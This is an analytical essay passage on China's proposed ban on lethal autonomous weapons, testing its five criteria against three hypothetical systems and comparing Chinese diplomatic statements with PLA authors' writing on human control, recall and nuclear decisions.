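China had a small part in press accounts of the dispute over autonomous weapons. The Russian newspaper Kommersant named Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of strict binding rules, and Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan as sceptics, but did not list China in either group. China abstained in November 2025, when 156 states supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). China was not among those five, so it may have voted for the resolution, abstained or not voted.

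Conditional support for a treaty has had little downside for China so far, because the conference gave governments no binding text to consider and critics focused on the treaty's opponents.

### The characteristics of an unacceptable weapon

In China's 2022 proposal, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has these characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough lethal payload and has the means to use it.
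2. **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or has control during the entire process of executing a task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can end the operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

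The ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, which is one of the 32 possible combinations. If lethality and autonomy together were enough, it would cover eight. These counts don't show how common each combination is, but they do show how easily an engineer could take a weapon out of the ban. Adding a switch that stops the weapon would be enough, even if it were otherwise as dangerous as before.

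China introduced the list with "include but not limited to". If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition narrows the ban, even though the phrase might sound as if it broadens it.

Indiscriminate killing is also already unlawful under Additional Protocol I, so China could not legally use a weapon that attacks regardless of targets, even one with no software. If the weapon also changed in unexpected ways and couldn't be stopped, it would endanger its owner's troops as much as the enemy's, so an army gives up very little by agreeing not to use it.

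The conditions for an acceptable weapon are much stricter. It may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time. Its use must also respect distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution. A weapon can fail these conditions without having all five characteristics of an unacceptable one, and China did not explain how states should treat a weapon that fits neither category.

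### Three systems tested

The systems in this test are hypothetical, but each resembles one that Chinese authors describe. A headquarters decision aid drafts plans and ranks them for a commander. A wingman drone flies ahead of a fighter and bombs a radar that the crew has assigned. A swarm receives an order to attack air-defence vehicles in a marked area for 40 minutes. It loses contact with its operator after 10 minutes and continues the mission.

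| Characteristic | Decision aid | Wingman drone | Swarm after losing contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | No, it has no payload | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the commander picks the plan | No, the crew assigns the target | Arguable |
| Impossible to terminate | No | No, while the link holds | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No, it looks for certain vehicles |
| Evolution | Possible, if it learns in use | No, if its software is fixed | No, if its training ends before launch |
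| Total | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Banned? | No | No | No |
| Meets the "acceptable" conditions? | Outside both categories | Yes, if its use is lawful and the link holds | No |

The proposed ban would not cover any of them.

China's proposal leaves out decision aids because China wants the talks to cover only platforms with a lethal payload. It therefore covers a drone with a single bomb but not software that ranks targets for a whole brigade. One reason is that the CCW deals with weapons. Yet China also defines the killing chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, and a decision aid works in the first three of these. Chinese officials do see a risk here, since Meng listed the growing use of large models in war decisions as part of a dangerous trend. The proposed ban would not address a risk that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described to VOA,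 which is that without clear limits commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

The wingman drone has one characteristic as long as its crew can call it back. If the link fails and the drone is programmed to carry on, nobody can terminate the attack, and the drone may count as autonomous as well. That depends on when "the entire process of executing a task" begins. If it begins with the crew's order, that order counts as human control, so no drone that someone sends to attack can be autonomous. If it begins after launch, even an ordinary homing missile is autonomous. China encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it seems to regard the point as unsettled.

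The swarm comes closest to falling under the ban. It is lethal, nobody can stop it, and whether it is autonomous again depends on when the task begins. But it chooses targets by type, so it wouldn't be killing indiscriminately in China's sense even if a fifth of its targets turned out to be lorries. Nor does it evolve, because the memory that an algorithm such as HG-STR gives each drone doesn't extend the swarm's abilities beyond what its makers expect. The swarm would fall under the ban only if its engineers removed the list of permitted targets and let the drones go on learning in flight until they did things nobody had foreseen.

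The swarm is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it during the last 30 of its 40 minutes. The engineers could fix this by making the drones hold fire whenever they lose contact, but jamming could then stop them from firing.

### How other proposals would treat the swarm

Like China, others have proposed bans with more than one condition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes a 2022 proposal by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden that also has two tiers. It would outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

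| Proposal | What it would ban | The swarm after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five characteristics | Not banned |
| Seven European states, 2022 | Lethal systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably not banned, since a commander sent it and answers for it |
| ICRC, 2026 | Unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people | Depends on how predictable it is, and banned if its target list includes soldiers |

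The European proposal would probably permit this swarm too. China's proposal is still much narrower, because the European text would ban a weapon that operated outside all command even if it could tell a tank from a bus.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon more broadly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The swarm and a wingman drone that picks its own targets both fit that description. The group reached provisional consensus on the wording, which suggests that China could accept it for working purposes. But the description only defines the scope of the talks, and governments can still disagree about which of these weapons to ban.

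### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It applies to China whatever happens at the CCW. Article 70 of China's National Defense Law affirms that the country observes its treaties. But China doesn't publish detailed procedures for these weapons reviews, according to Gerald Mako of Cambridge University in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026).

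Mako looked for signs that Chinese designers build the law of war into their systems early, such as records that explain a machine's decisions or auditable measures of proportionality. He found little public evidence of either, and concludes that China's system often subordinates the law to military priorities. The incentives he describes are real, since the state wants AI in the forces quickly and the party controls the companies, procurement and reviewers. But his evidence is mostly an absence of documents, and the PLA generally keeps its rules secret. He also acknowledges, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), that other major powers disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

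A review of the swarm would be difficult even for an open and well-staffed office. Suppose its software correctly recognizes 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers. On a test range with 200 launchers and 800 lorries, it would pick out 190 launchers and 16 lorries, so about 8 per cent of its targets would be wrong. On a motorway with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, it would pick out 9 or 10 launchers and 40 lorries, so about 80 per cent would be wrong. (These figures are invented.)

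The software is the same in both places, so a reviewer can't sensibly approve it once for all uses. The approval would have to name the kinds of area where commanders may use it, and someone would have to check before each launch that the area is one of those kinds. China asked for something similar in 2022, when it wrote that regulation should depend on the scenario and the degree of autonomy. If the PLA has such a procedure, it has not made it public.

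### Diplomats and officers compared

| Question | What China has told other governments | What military authors write |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | The 2022 paper doesn't require it, but Meng says final authority over weapons stays with people | Divided: Yuan Yun and colleagues would let machines permit attacks in air defence, while Hong wants people to keep the "right to fire" |
| Supervision | "Necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life | Sheng, Liang and Song expect people to supervise and perhaps later to leave the loop |
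| Preset rules | Each country decides on its own measures | Sheng, Liang and Song want rules written in advance to become the main work of command |
| Recall | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear |
| Nuclear use | People keep control of the decision | Yuan and colleagues leave weapons that can cause mass casualties to people, while Li Minghai expects machines to make strategic decisions one day |

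The military writing conflicts most clearly with China's diplomatic commitments on recall. China's condition requires a working communications link at every moment, while Wang and Yan want drones that can operate without one. On approval and supervision, the diplomatic texts are loose enough to accommodate most of the officers' positions.

The military writing and the diplomatic commitments are closest on nuclear weapons. Five years before the Lima statement, Yuan and colleagues wrote in *PLA Daily* that people should make the final decision at the strategic level. Other Chinese-language work on AI pays less attention to nuclear command. Jia and Wang think AI does not affect nuclear stability, but they mean the balance between states, not who gives the order. Rong and Hu worry that human authority to fire weakens deterrence. They were writing about autonomous weapons in general, but their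 argument would be most dangerous if applied to nuclear forces.

If Li Minghai's "strategic decisions" include nuclear ones, his forecast is the only one in the table that directly contradicts the nuclear pledge. The forecast was conditional, and he did not recommend giving machines nuclear weapons.

The pledge also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns of an attack, and a leader with minutes to decide depends heavily on that software. China says it will not use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would have to judge whether an attack has really begun.

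An invented example shows what a person adds. Suppose warning software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 such days bring about 100 false alarms and one real one, so a leader should assume that almost any alarm is false. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 100 a day. Then 100,000 days would bring 1,000 real alarms and 99 false ones, and about 91 per cent of alarms would be genuine. The software gives the same warning in both cases. The leader knows whether there is a crisis, but can use that knowledge only if there is time and somebody has explained how often the system is wrong. Without both the time and the explanation, human control of the decision is worth much less.

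Neither government has set up a way to check the other's compliance with the pledge. Asia Financial reported that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks.

### A ban that affects very little

The simplest explanation of the apparent gap is that the military writing and the diplomatic commitments conflict little, because the proposed ban is so narrow. The three-system test supports this. Kania warned in 2018 that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could implicitly legitimize everything else, including fully autonomous systems that lack one of them. Mako makes the same criticism of the cumulative threshold and says that China kept it unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

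On 13 April 2018, the day China's delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as Kania noted. The timing also suggests that officials did not expect the ban to affect swarms, though the diplomats and the air force may not have talked to each other.

However, the ban's narrowness can't explain the conflict over recall, which arises from the conditions for acceptable weapons. It also doesn't fit well with Meng's remarks, in which he opposed lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control and named none of the other characteristics. By his standard, the swarm would be objectionable from the moment it lost contact. The explanation therefore works well for the 2022 ban but poorly for what Chinese officials say when they speak more freely.

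### Deliberate ambiguity

Kania suggested in 2018 that China might be keeping its position vague on purpose, so that it could side with supporters of a ban while developing the weapons. She connected this with the PLA's concept of legal warfare, which treats law as a means of restricting an opponent. She added that China might also want to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on these weapons matters more.

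Several facts fit her account. China supported a binding protocol in 2016, left it out of its 2018 paper and called for a ban days later. It now supports a treaty when conditions are mature, but abstained on the 2025 resolution. It has left open the meaning of the terms, above all "human control", that would determine whether the PLA's future weapons comply. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also list strategic ambiguity among the principles of the Chinese debate.

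But the five characteristics are unusually specific, and China has repeated them for years. A government that wanted only to be vague would hardly have published such a list. Vague wording is also normal in talks that need consensus. The seven European states asked for "appropriate human control" without settling what that means, and few people see this as an attempt to deceive. In 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 4*, Chinese delegates proposed making the discussion more concrete by examining human-machine interaction in terms of a weapon's physical characteristics, its effects on the environment and its capacity to learn.

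This explanation is the hardest to test because no public document shows what Chinese officials intended. Kania presented it as a possibility, which still seems right. The same vagueness would result if the foreign ministry and the PLA disagreed and the diplomats could promise only what both would accept.

### Essays that bind nobody

There is also some reason to discount the gap, because the officers' essays are speculation that binds nobody, and the officers contradict one another. The PLA's reluctance to delegate makes full autonomy less likely too, as Kania argued. She mentioned a Chinese chatbot whose operators took it offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Officers who answer to the party have good reason to be careful with unpredictable software.

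The essays are more than theory because some of the machines exist and some of the authors, including Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, hold important posts. The state-owned maker of the Atlas swarm has demonstrated it, and according to Mako, the GJ-11 attack drone has reached operational testing. These systems don't prove that the PLA will let drones choose targets without supervision.

The essays that reassure foreign readers are not binding either, and most of the diplomatic statements have no legal force. This helps to explain how the contradictions can last, since no official has to resolve them, but it doesn't explain why they concern recall in particular.

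### Control through rules

The remaining explanation is that diplomats and officers both use "control" to mean command through orders and limits, without approval of each strike. China's 2022 paper supports this reading better than any other text. It allows acceptable weapons "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are "always under human control", and the test it gives is whether people can suspend them. It describes autonomy as a way to carry out missions people have assigned.

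Kania wrote that the PLA seemed to have fewer instinctive objections than others to a human on the loop, and Mako thinks China's position is closer to supervision than to direct approval of every targeting decision. The 2011 edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The definition, as Kania quotes it, does not require human approval. Officers who would have people design the rules use "control" in a similar way.

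Some Chinese statements suggest that a human must judge the targets. Jiang Bin's criticism of the United States makes little sense if China accepts that software may decide whom to kill within preset limits. In 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will, Chinese delegates also called concepts such as "meaningful human control" inspiring and constructive, and that phrase usually implies human judgement about targets. Mako goes further and writes that China has consistently demanded meaningful human control. But the 2022 paper uses only "human control", which leaves it less clear whether somebody has to look at the target.

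Even on this reading, a commander who relies on rules alone doesn't meet China's condition. A time limit ends the swarm's mission after 40 minutes, and a target list spares the buses that the software recognizes, but neither lets anybody suspend the attack in minute 15. Control through rules therefore explains most of the table, including the lack of any demand for approval of each strike, but not the swarm that keeps attacking after losing contact.

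China could remove that conflict by relaxing its condition, for example by accepting weapons that nobody can contact as long as they attack only radars and stop after a fixed time. It could also keep the condition and require drones to hold fire when the link fails, which is not what Wang and Yan want. Chinese diplomats could make this choice during the expert group's two-year mandate.
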